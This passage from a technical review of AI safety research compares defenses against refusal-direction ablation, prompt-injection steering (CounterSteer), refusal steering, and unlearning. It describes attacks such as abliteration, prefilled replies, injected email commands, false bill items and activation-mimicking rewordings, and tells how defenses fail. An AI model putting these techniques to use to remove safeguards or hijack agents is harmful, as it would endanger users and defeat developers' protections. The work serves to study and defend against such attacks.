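2.13² ÷ (0.39² + 0.39²) ≈ 15

After INSEP's usual 150 training steps, the gap had shrunk to 0.09 and the standard deviation had grown to 1.33, which gives about 0.002.

Each training step begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. INSEP picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, computes a new refusal direction from them, and adjusts the model to make them harder to tell apart. These prompts are the hardest cases for the defense, and training on them is meant to prepare the model for attackers who measure the direction with other prompts. INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, and to refuse harmful requests even when someone else has written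 an agreeable start to its reply.

Without these extra objectives, a model could make harmful and harmless requests look alike by ceasing to distinguish them, and then it wouldn't refuse at all. The defended model still distinguishes them. Brugere and colleagues measured how often a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one along a given direction. For the refusal direction, this fell from 99.7 percent to 48.8 percent, about the same as guessing. For another direction, which they chose to separate the two groups as well as possible, it was still 99.9 percent.

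An attacker could presumably remove that direction instead, so Brugere and colleagues tried it. They scored the results with a classifier that rates compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. On the undefended model, removing the second direction raised the harm score to 0.395, compared with 0.540 for the usual refusal direction. On the defended model, the scores were 0.036 and 0.032. The second direction already separates the requests at the model's first layer, before any decision to refuse, so it probably tracks what the prompts are about.

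Like DSA, INSEP gets much of its improvement from ordinary training. Brugere and colleagues combine harm and answer quality into a single score. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.47, and the full method raises this to 0.88. Training with only the behavioral objectives, and no attempt to reduce separability, achieved more than half of that improvement, reaching 0.69. Choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones added only about 0.02.

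### Seven defenses against five attacks

Most defenses against abliteration were introduced with tests against only one such attack, on a few models. Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six, ReFAT, ART and AMRA, are designed to resist abliteration. The other three, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and Booster (a defense against harmful fine-tuning), are not, but they might resist it anyway.

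Three of the five attacks remove the refusal direction or a set of related directions from the weights. The fourth searches automatically for the best edit, and in the fifth the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. For the first four, the testers looked for refusal again in every defended model and let the attacker choose the most effective version of the edit. They trained each defense three times and repeated three of the attacks three times on each trained model, because the results of both training and attacks vary by chance.

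The composite score is a product:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest quality score × share of knowledge kept

Harm is the average over the five attacks. The quality scores are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Only the lowest of the three counts, so refusing fewer harmless requests can't offset incoherent replies. The last factor is the model's score on a general knowledge test divided by the undefended model's score, capped at 1.

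For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, the harm scores were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, an average of 0.0754. The lowest quality score was 0.936, because the model refused 6.4 percent of harmless requests. It lost no knowledge. The composite is therefore

(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865

The undefended model had an average harm of 0.504 and a lowest quality score of 0.949, which gives 0.470.

An attacker doesn't have to settle for the average attack, so Brugere and colleagues also calculated the composite with the highest of the five harm scores. INSEP's highest was 0.171, from the automated search:

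(1 − 0.171) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.776

Latent adversarial training shows why this second figure is needed. On the same model, it almost completely stopped the attack that writes the start of the reply, with a harm score of 0.002, but the automated search reached 0.862. Its average was 0.355, its lowest quality score 0.833 and its share of knowledge kept 0.991:

average harm: (1 − 0.355) × 0.833 × 0.991 ≈ 0.53

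worst attack: (1 − 0.862) × 0.833 × 0.991 ≈ 0.11

These are the averages across models. AMRA's cover seven models, because it doesn't work with the design of the eighth.

| Defense | Average harm | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
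| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defense | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases (AMRA) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

With ReFAT, average harm across attacks was higher than with no defense, but harm under the worst attack was slightly lower. ReFAT reduced harm from the automated search, which is usually the strongest attack on undefended models, but increased harm from the other attacks.

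INSEP had the best composite score on average harm for all eight models. It was weakest on Mistral-7B, where the attacks reached harm scores between 0.23 and 0.37 and ART nearly matched it. On Phi-4, INSEP raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from about 10 to 22 percent.

### Low harm from a broken model

If the defenses had been ranked by harm score alone, another defense would have beaten INSEP on six of the eight models, but in each case that defense had damaged the model. Latent adversarial training reduced the harm score on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused about 87 percent of harmless requests. AMRA scored 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17 percent of replies addressed the question. Circuit breakers scored 0.011 on Mistral-7B but left 38 percent of replies incoherent.

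On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's average harm was 0.063, lower than INSEP's 0.075. But only 52.7 percent of its replies addressed the question, and its knowledge score fell from 0.782 to 0.663, or 84.8 percent of the original:

(1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.42

This is below the undefended model's 0.47.

The damage can also look like caution. When Brugere and colleagues sent 500 harmful requests to a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained with ART, 163 of the replies were evasive, typically stating that the model wasn't sure what the user meant. They suspected it might comply if pressed, so they asked again. It never complied, and nearly always repeated the same sentence word for word. The model had trouble with harmless questions too, failing to address about a third of those in the quality test.

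Other researchers could reasonably weight these losses differently. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept many more refusals in exchange for a small reduction in harm, and a composite that simply multiplies the scores doesn't allow for that. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the composite to anyone choosing a defense.

### How far can INSEP's lead be trusted?

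Brugere and colleagues designed the winning method, the benchmark and the composite score. They also had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from published descriptions, and they ran most of the rival defenses with default settings. Those defaults sometimes suited the models poorly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's harm scores with circuit breakers were nearly identical to the undefended model's.

A further test covered 100 configurations each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5-7B. The best composite score for circuit breakers rose from 0.459 to 0.763, and AMRA and ART also passed 0.7. INSEP's best was 0.949. The order at the top didn't change, but rivals that had looked no better than an undefended model turned out to be fairly effective. Each figure comes from one training run, so luck may have raised some of them. The benchmark didn't include DeepRefusal, fail-closed alignment, *Bait-and-Recover*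 or DSA, and nobody has compared all these defenses under the same attacks.

Most of the attacks also measured the refusal direction with prompts from the public collections used in INSEP's training. Brugere and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts from a different collection. The harm score was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it, so INSEP's protection doesn't seem to depend on the attacker using prompts from the training collections.

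INSEP's protection depends on which tokens the attacker measures. It normally hides the difference between harmful and harmless requests only at the last token of the prompt. When the attack on Llama-3.2-1B could also use the four tokens before it, the worst harm score rose from 0.146 to 0.328. Brugere and colleagues then trained a version of INSEP that covered all five positions, which lowered the score to 0.133. This test included both an adapted attack and a repair, but the attacker moved only to nearby tokens and the defender knew exactly which ones.

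A more serious threat would be an attacker who uses gradients instead of averages to find the direction that most effectively stops the defended model from refusing. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. Their method, INSEP, resembles older image defenses that made the attacker's gradient useless but didn't eliminate the adversarial images. INSEP disrupts the attacker's measurement, but the model must still have some internal mechanism for refusing. Coalson and Hong's results suggest that the missing test could matter, since the optimized direction more than doubled the attack's success against DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. Against latent adversarial training on the same model, however, the optimized direction succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the ordinary averaged direction.

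Brugere and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on one model, training each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. INSEP's harm score rose to 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727, and four of the seven defenses did worse than no defense. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark because it didn't separate one defense from another. That makes sense for a ranking, but a developer releasing weights has to plan for both attacks. INSEP makes the attack that takes less effort much less effective, but does almost nothing against a short fine-tuning run.

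## Does a steering defense work when the attacker knows the steering vector?

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the steering, so a steering defense can help only when the developer runs the model and limits attackers to text input. Even then, if the weights and the steering vector are public, an attacker can rebuild the defended model on their own hardware and search for text that gets past the defense.

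The most favorable evidence on this question comes from CounterSteer, a defense that Russinovich, at Microsoft, published in September 2026.

### Commands hidden in retrieved text

CounterSteer protects AI agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts a command in a web page, email or document that someone else's agent might read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize recent emails, one of which tells it to forward the rest to a stranger.

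Russinovich tests two kinds of attack separately. In a tool hijack, the agent does something the user never asked for, such as forwarding emails. In parameter manipulation, the agent does what the user asked but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different recipient. CounterSteer doesn't try to stop attacks in which the user has told the agent to follow any instructions in a document, since obeying is then arguably correct.

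The attacker controls only the text that tools return. Everything about the defense is public, including the vector, its strength and the layers where it applies.

### Finding a direction that controls obedience

CounterSteer needs a new direction for each model, and finding it takes five steps. The first is to collect many nearly identical agent runs, each with a planted command. The runs vary in how much authority the command claims, whose voice it imitates, what it asks for, and whether the user has agreed to follow the document's instructions. The model obeys in some runs and resists in others. Russinovich records the activations on the command's tokens and compares only runs with the same source material, so that a difference in topic isn't mistaken for a difference in obedience.

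The second step takes the usual difference of averages between obeyed and resisted runs, which gives one candidate direction per layer. The third step ranks the candidates by how closely the directions from separate portions of the data agree, and by how well each direction distinguishes obeyed from resisted commands at a level of claimed authority left out of the fit. It eliminates most of the candidates.

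The fourth step tests whether the direction causes the model to obey planted commands. Subtracting it must make the model obey fewer of them, and adding it must make the model obey more, without stopping the model from doing its job. Adding it raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62 to 83 percent on GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the five models tested. Adding random directions of the same size never raised attack success. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every planted command, so only subtraction could be tested on it.

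Two directions that had separated attacks cleanly failed this test. One seemed to represent prohibition, but steering along it left attack success at about 30 percent. Russinovich concludes that it reflects the model's decision instead of causing it. The other, which distinguishes a user's words from a tool's output, affects obedience in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B, so a direction that works in one model may not work in another.

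In the last step, Russinovich refits the surviving direction on more data and searches for layers and a strength that reduce attacks without making the model stop acting.

### The edit

At three layers, CounterSteer replaces each activation h with

h′ = |h| × (h − ασd) ÷ |h − ασd|

Here d is the unit-length direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along d, and α sets the strength of the edit. The subtraction weakens the direction, and the rest of the formula restores the activation's original length, so the edit only rotates the activation.

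Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, d is (1, 0), and ασ is 3. The subtraction gives (0, 4), and restoring the length gives (0, 5), so nothing remains along d. For an activation twice as long, (6, 8), the subtraction gives (3, 8), and restoring the length to 10 gives about (3.5, 9.4). The component along d falls from 60 percent of the length to 35 percent. The same edit has less effect on a longer activation, which an attacker can exploit.

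CounterSteer applies this edit only while the model reads a tool's output, not while it reads the user's request or writes its own text. The edit applies to every tool output, so the attacker has no detector to fool and has to find text that still works as a command after the subtraction.

### Tests against stronger and stronger attackers

The success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on the five models fell from 10–49 percent to 0.6–7.9 percent. On web pages held out from development, tool hijacks fell from 98 percent to zero (0 of 52) on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, the two models tested most thoroughly. Parameter manipulation fell from 96 to 13.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 100 to 17.3 percent on Qwen3-30B.

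Russinovich also replayed the successful entries from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to write injections against several defended systems. None of the 2,052 attacks worked on gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because contestants wrote the attacks for other models and only 128 worked on gpt-oss-20b without a defense. Only those 128 can show whether CounterSteer helps, and with no successes among them, the true success rate for such attacks could still be a little over 2 percent.

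A black-box search then tried 24 wordings of each attack on 18 samples, using only the agent's output as feedback. At least one wording worked on 3 of the 18 tool-hijack samples and 13 of the 18 parameter-manipulation samples. For parameter manipulation, 30 percent of individual attempts succeeded against the defense. Without the defense, 71 percent succeeded, and at least one wording worked on every sample. With so few samples, the true share of breakable cases could be from 6 to 39 percent for tool hijacks and from 49 to 88 percent for parameter manipulation. A larger search might also succeed on more of the tool-hijack samples. About 3 of 432 tool-hijack attempts worked, but if attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

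These counts include cases where the agent did roughly what the attacker wanted. When Russinovich counted only cases where the agent delivered the attacker's exact text, each search succeeded on just one sample.

The adaptive AutoDojo attack, which rewrites its injections over six rounds, succeeded 67.3 percent of the time on undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 percent with CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer reduced the rate from 73.0 to 18.8 percent. It helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 37.7 to 30.7 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the attack's starting texts accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 points, so rewriting added only 2.8. There may have been few other successful injections to find, or six rounds may have been too few to find them.

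The strongest attacker had white-box access. In one test, the attacker used the published method to build a vector very close to the real one, then used gradients to search for text to add to each injection. None of 12 attacks worked, compared with 5 of 12 without the defense. In another test, Russinovich gave the attacker the exact vector and steering strength and let it compute gradients through the defended model. At most 2 of 52 tool hijacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate between 1 and 13 percent.

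CounterSteer doesn't seem to depend on keeping its vector secret. But the gradient search used to test this could only add a short string to an existing injection, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient searches unreliable on text. The same kind of search was inconclusive on Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, a search aimed at parameter manipulation found nothing new, but Russinovich doesn't count this as robustness because the search mostly failed to make progress.

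One attack targeted the formula by trying to lengthen the activations on the injected command. Lengthening them by 25 percent would have been enough, since weakening the edit by the equivalent amount raised parameter manipulation from 9.6 to 59.6 percent. The attack failed because none of 14 ways of writing the text lengthened them by more than 0.6 percent. But the test also showed that protection disappears quickly when the edit is slightly too weak.

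The obvious next attack would be to write commands that already have little strength along d. Russinovich lists this as untested. The gradient attack might have found such text by accident, but it could change only the added string. AutoDojo could rewrite the whole command but did not use the vector. An agent that used the vector to rewrite the whole command would be a much harder test.

### Why parameter manipulation gets through

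To find when the model's compliance is determined, Russinovich trained linear probes to distinguish successful parameter attacks from failed ones. Probes on the injected text ranked a successful attack above a failed one 52.7 percent of the time, little better than chance. Probes at the point where the model wrote the altered detail did so 82 to 90 percent of the time.

Transcripts suggest that CounterSteer acts too early to stop parameter manipulation. It acts while the model reads retrieved text, which is when a tool hijack seems to depend on the model treating that text as a command. In parameter manipulation, the model first quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and later adopts it, typically writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output. The decision appears only in this later text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. It may still begin earlier, because linear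 probes can miss a signal that isn't encoded linearly.

With steering at the later point, 4 of 65 static attacks succeeded, compared with 5 without it, and the search over wordings still broke 11 of 18 samples. Earlier computation may already have determined the model's response by then.

The wording of an attack also matters. CounterSteer reduced the success of commands that claimed authority by 65 to 79 percent, but reduced the success of plain commands by only 34 percent. A bland note that a detail needs correcting can look like ordinary information. The winning attack in AutoDojo's banking tasks also looked like ordinary information. Users in those tasks told the agent to pay what a document said they owed, and the attack was a false item on a bill, with no command in it.

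### What CounterSteer costs and who tested it

Russinovich compared CounterSteer with several other defenses on gpt-oss-20b. AGRI uses a probe to detect injections and then inserts a warning into the model's reasoning. CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored record of the retrieved text. The last column gives performance on ordinary tasks as a share of the undefended model's.

| Defense | Fixed attacks | AutoDojo | Ordinary performance kept |
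|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 14.3% | 78.0% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 30.5% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard | 20.5% | 52.7% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 58.2% |
| Protect AI's filter | 3.4% | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |

Three defenses did better than CounterSteer against both kinds of attack, but they lost much more ordinary performance. SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model on examples of injections, is a closer rival. It held AutoDojo's success rate to 16.0 percent, kept 90.4 percent of ordinary performance and let through only 1 of 18 samples in the parameter search, though its training had covered the same styles of wording. Nasr and colleagues broke a related defense, Meta-SecAlign, with a stronger attack, so a low success rate for AutoDojo doesn't guarantee that a defense will withstand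 other attacks.

Another run of CounterSteer kept 94.4 percent of ordinary performance. Both figures include correct answers that the automatic checker rejected because of unusual spaces and hyphens. Without those answers, the figure is about 85 percent. Performance drops more when the model has to reason closely about retrieved text. When Russinovich presented general knowledge questions as tool output, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 70.2 percent, while scores on arithmetic problems didn't change. CounterSteer doesn't affect conversations with no tool output.

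Much of this damage to ordinary tasks comes from disturbing the activations at all, since two random directions of the same size did more damage. Some of the protection may also come from the disturbance. On the data used for fitting, attack success rates with random directions ranged from 0 to 47.7 percent, so at least one random direction stopped every attack. On a separate set, attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1 percent with a random one, but with only six random directions for comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the fitted direction controls obedience than that it accounts for all the protection.

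Russinovich designed CounterSteer, ran all these tests and rebuilt several of the rival defenses. Russinovich took precautions, such as fixing the settings in advance and using each held-out test set once, which caught at least one mistake. A modified version of CounterSteer halved parameter manipulation during development but did worse than the original on the held-out data (16.7 percent against 4.2), so Russinovich rejected it. However, the gradient attacks and the search over wordings used development samples. Russinovich has released the vectors, data and attack code, so other teams can attack the defense with their own methods. Until a strong outside attack fails, the white-box result rests on attacks devised by the defense's own designer.

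### Steering toward refusal

Most steering defenses against jailbreaks add the refusal direction. Activation steering (AST) adds it to every prompt, CAST only to prompts whose activations match a certain pattern, and AdaSteer in an amount that depends on how harmful the prompt seems. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the steering vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

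Here λ sets the steering strength, and Δ is a matrix trained to map harmful prompts' activations to the refusal direction r and harmless prompts' activations to zero. To get the zeros, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts, find the directions in which those activations are almost zero, and let Δ respond only to those directions.

Suppose harmless prompts give activations along the first coordinate, such as (4, 0) and (2, 0), and a harmful prompt gives (4, 2). Δ can then multiply r by half the second coordinate, so the harmless prompts get no steering and the harmful one gets all of r. But if the harmful prompt is reworded to give (4, 0.5), it gets only a quarter of r, and if it is reworded to give (4, 0), it gets none. The attacker's goal is therefore to make a harmful request produce activations like those of harmless prompts. The Crescendo conversations that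 Bullwinkel and colleagues studied seem to do this without the attacker knowing the activations.

CounterSteer avoids this weakness by being always on, but it's unclear how much that helps. On Qwen3-30B, AutoDojo succeeded 41.1 percent of the time against AGRI, which relies on a detector, and 18.8 percent of the time against CounterSteer. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer. When AGRI failed, its detector had often caught the attack, but the model carried it out despite the warning.

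Canesse and colleagues compared AST, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on PatchBench, a collection of 400 cases in which a model gave a harmful answer. They started with 27,870 prompts from public jailbreak collections, tried the suitable ones on eight open-weight models, and used automatic ranking and human review to select the 50 clearest failures for each model. Because every case is a real failure, a defense gets no credit for stopping a request that the model already refused.

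They then created 29 variations of each prompt. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five keep the structure but ask for something harmless, and five use the alarming words in a harmless question. One score is the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the steered model refuses. The other is the share of harmless variations it doesn't refuse. These are averages over four small models:

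| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless variations not refused | Change in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | none |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

A general test can miss the damage CAST does. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the knowledge score by only 0.07 points but raised the refusal rate on harmless variations by 26.3 points. On Gemma-3-4B, the knowledge score fell by 0.52 points and the refusal rate rose by 22.0. Few questions on a general test resemble the harmful requests that the steering targets, so most never trigger it.

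AlphaSteer wrongly refused the fewest harmless variations on average, but it still lowered the knowledge score by about 10 points on both Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The method protects prompts whose activations resemble those of the harmless sample used to build Δ, and the activations of exam questions may not. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of its false refusals were of prompts that shared the harmful request's structure, and few were of prompts that shared the request's words.

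The harmful variations are a static attack, yet on Gemma-3-4B, CAST refused only 58.5 percent of harmful prompts and AlphaSteer only 65.8 percent after simple changes such as paraphrases and misspellings. The score for harmless prompts may be too high, because it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one.

### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting answers in a particular format. Such steering can make jailbreaks easier even for an attacker who doesn't know about it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested steering toward two harmless goals on three older models. One vector made the models more willing to answer, and the other made them reply in JSON. Both vectors were built from harmless instructions.

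As intended, the willingness vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON replies from 61 to 74 percent. But when Xiong and colleagues sent 400 harmful HarmBench requests with no jailbreak, the willingness vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's from 0 to 11.5 percent. An automated jailbreak that already succeeded 77 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B reached 95 percent with the willingness vector and 88.75 percent with the JSON vector. Two other jailbreaks also succeeded more often, though that test used only 50 requests.

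The first result isn't surprising, since the willingness vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' predictions most over the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. Steering a model to open with JSON may therefore make it less likely to open with a refusal. The added risk shrank when they included harmful prompts in the data used to build the willingness vector.

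In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general cause. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward or away from traits such as sycophancy and openness, then tested them on 100 harmful requests with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

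The overlap between a trait's vector and the refusal direction was a good predictor of the vector's effect on attack success, unlike the trait's name. In five of the six models, under one of the jailbreaks, the overlap accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in how much different vectors changed attack success. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks easier, while a vector that pointed along it made them harder but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. The smallest model did not show this pattern.

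Removing the overlap with the refusal direction does not make steering safe, which suggests that the overlap is not the whole cause. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, using the same projection as in directional ablation. On average, this reduced the change in attack success by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may turn what is left of the vector back into a signal that suppresses refusal.

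Some harmless vectors are less risky. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward Spanish, French, lowercase text or bold text. In seven of the eight cases, fewer than 11 percent of harmful requests succeeded. Tampering with the example texts used to compute the vectors raised the rate to between 20 and 55 percent. Removing the overlap with the refusal direction undid about 82 percent of that increase. This was far more than Li and colleagues achieved, probably because the tampering targeted that one direction.

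## Does editing the place where knowledge is stored delete it or hide it?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so the knowledge stored in them remains. To remove dangerous knowledge, a developer has to change the weights, and the obvious approach is to find where the model stores a fact and edit that place. Even if the model then stops giving the old answer, the fact may still be in the weights, and a differently worded question or a little retraining could recover it.

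### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses causal tracing to select where to edit. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the model. The first uses a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The second adds random noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", and the third keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.6 in the third, restoring that activation recovers 0.5 of the lost probability. For many facts, the largest effects appear in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

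ROME treats a matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that carries facts about the subject comes out. ROME uses gradients to find an output m that would make the model give the new answer, then changes W so that k produces m. The simplest way to do this is

W′ = W + (m − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (k · k)

Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), and k is (1, 0), so Wk is (3, 1). If the desired output m is (1, 4), the difference is (−2, 3), and the formula adds it to the first column of W. The new rows are (1, 0) and (4, 2), so k now produces (1, 4). An input of (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k, still produces (0, 2). But an input of (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with k, used to produce (1.8, 2.2) and now produces (0.6, 4.0), so its output shifts by 60 percent of the difference. ROME's full formula uses statistics from ordinary text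 to reduce these side effects. Researchers call the change a rank-one edit because it is the product of one column and one row.

Hase and colleagues tested in 2023 whether tracing finds the right place to edit. They edited facts at many layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but tracing was almost no help in choosing one, even when the goal was to erase a fact. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little.

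This result is less surprising than it sounds, because tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to bring an answer back, while an edit needs a place where the model can write a stronger competing answer. Many places will do, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. But outweighing the old answer doesn't erase it, so the result casts doubt on whether successful edits delete anything, as well as on tracing.

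### Telling deletion from hiding

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of deletion. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the usual randomness of training. With θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

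I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. Earlier versions of the test retrained a model on the forgotten facts and counted how many steps it took to get them right. That can't separate a model that remembers the facts from one that is learning them afresh. Deeb and Roger instead split the forgotten facts into two groups that have nothing to do with each other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. Knowing when some events happened doesn't reveal the dates of others, so if the model improves on the second group, the information must still have been in its weights. They report

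recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

If the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned model 72 percent, the recovery rate is 90 percent. On four-choice questions, a model that had lost everything would still guess 25 percent correctly, so the lowest realistic recovery rate here is about 31 percent.

The study tested three methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget and to keep doing well on other text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the activations at certain layers when the model reads harmful text. The third method trains the model on random wrong answers. The facts to be forgotten were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge filtered to remove overlapping questions. For every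 method and every set of facts, retraining on 628 facts recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy on 157 others. Retraining recovered most of the dates even when RMU was applied strongly enough to badly damage the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

Recovery was much lower for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. It stayed below 35 percent for both gradient difference and training on wrong answers, which is close to guessing. Newly taught facts seem easier to remove, so a test that relies on them can make an unlearning method look much better than it is.

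Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays dropped from 98 to 35 percent, while accuracy on the birthdays the model was meant to keep was 82 percent. The edit to the later layers had blocked facts that were still stored in the early layers, and retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 percent.

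A high recovery rate is good evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove that it deleted them. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some of them might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, where learning one part naturally helps with the others.

The 88 percent figure applies to methods from 2024 and earlier that weren't designed to locate particular facts. Researchers have since turned to better-chosen edits, training models to withstand tampering, and filtering dangerous text out of the training data.

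### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo and colleagues used the relearning test to check whether choosing a better location to edit helps. They compared editing the MLP layers that look up a fact with editing the parts selected by output tracing, their term for causal tracing and similar methods. These methods tend to select the parts that extract a fact.

Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They chose 16 or 64 athletes from a set of 1,567 who play baseball, basketball or football, and trained the model to name one of the two wrong sports for each. Probes located the lookup in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models. Probes couldn't do this for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For CounterFact, they first found the parts of the model that act directly on the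 final answer, then the MLP layers that supply those parts with information.

Every edit used the same kind of fine-tuning, restricted to the selected parts. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters, so a difference between them couldn't come from one edit having more weights available to change.

When the questions had the same wording as in training, all the edits worked about equally well. But when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple choice, models gave the new sport more often after lookup edits than after any other edit, by more than 40 percentage points. In a related experiment, the goal was to make models forget that all the basketball players played basketball. The first two columns show how often the models still gave the correct sport, so lower is better.

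| Parts trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching (a faster kind of output tracing) | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

With attribution patching, the model still picked the right sport from a list more than three-quarters of the time, despite a perfect-looking result in the first column. Lookup edits did best, though training the whole model came fairly close.

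In the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes, then tested it on the other half. Models with edits located by output tracing recovered as much as 63 percent of the other half's sports, while those with lookup edits recovered only about 20 percent.

That gap is large mostly because output tracing does so badly. Training the whole model, all the MLP layers or even a random selection of parts gave results that Guo and colleagues describe as competitive with lookup edits. The test was also small, with only 8 or 32 athletes in the half that counted toward the result. And because there were only three sports, a model with no knowledge would get 33 percent by guessing, so 20 percent is below chance. An attacker who knew that the edit always substituted a wrong sport could rule out the model's answer, guess between the other two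 and be right half the time. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the edited weights still contain information about the correct answers.

Guo and colleagues could not tell from two other tasks which edit was best. In one, they edited the model to answer "golf" for every athlete in a given sport. When that sport was basketball, retraining on half the players restored full accuracy on the rest after every edit. This wasn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because the correct answer was the same for every player, so the model could relearn it from half of them. In the other task, CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7 percent accuracy, wherever the edit had been made. The researchers conclude that the retraining was too weak to tell the edits apart, which is a better reading than calling all of them durable.

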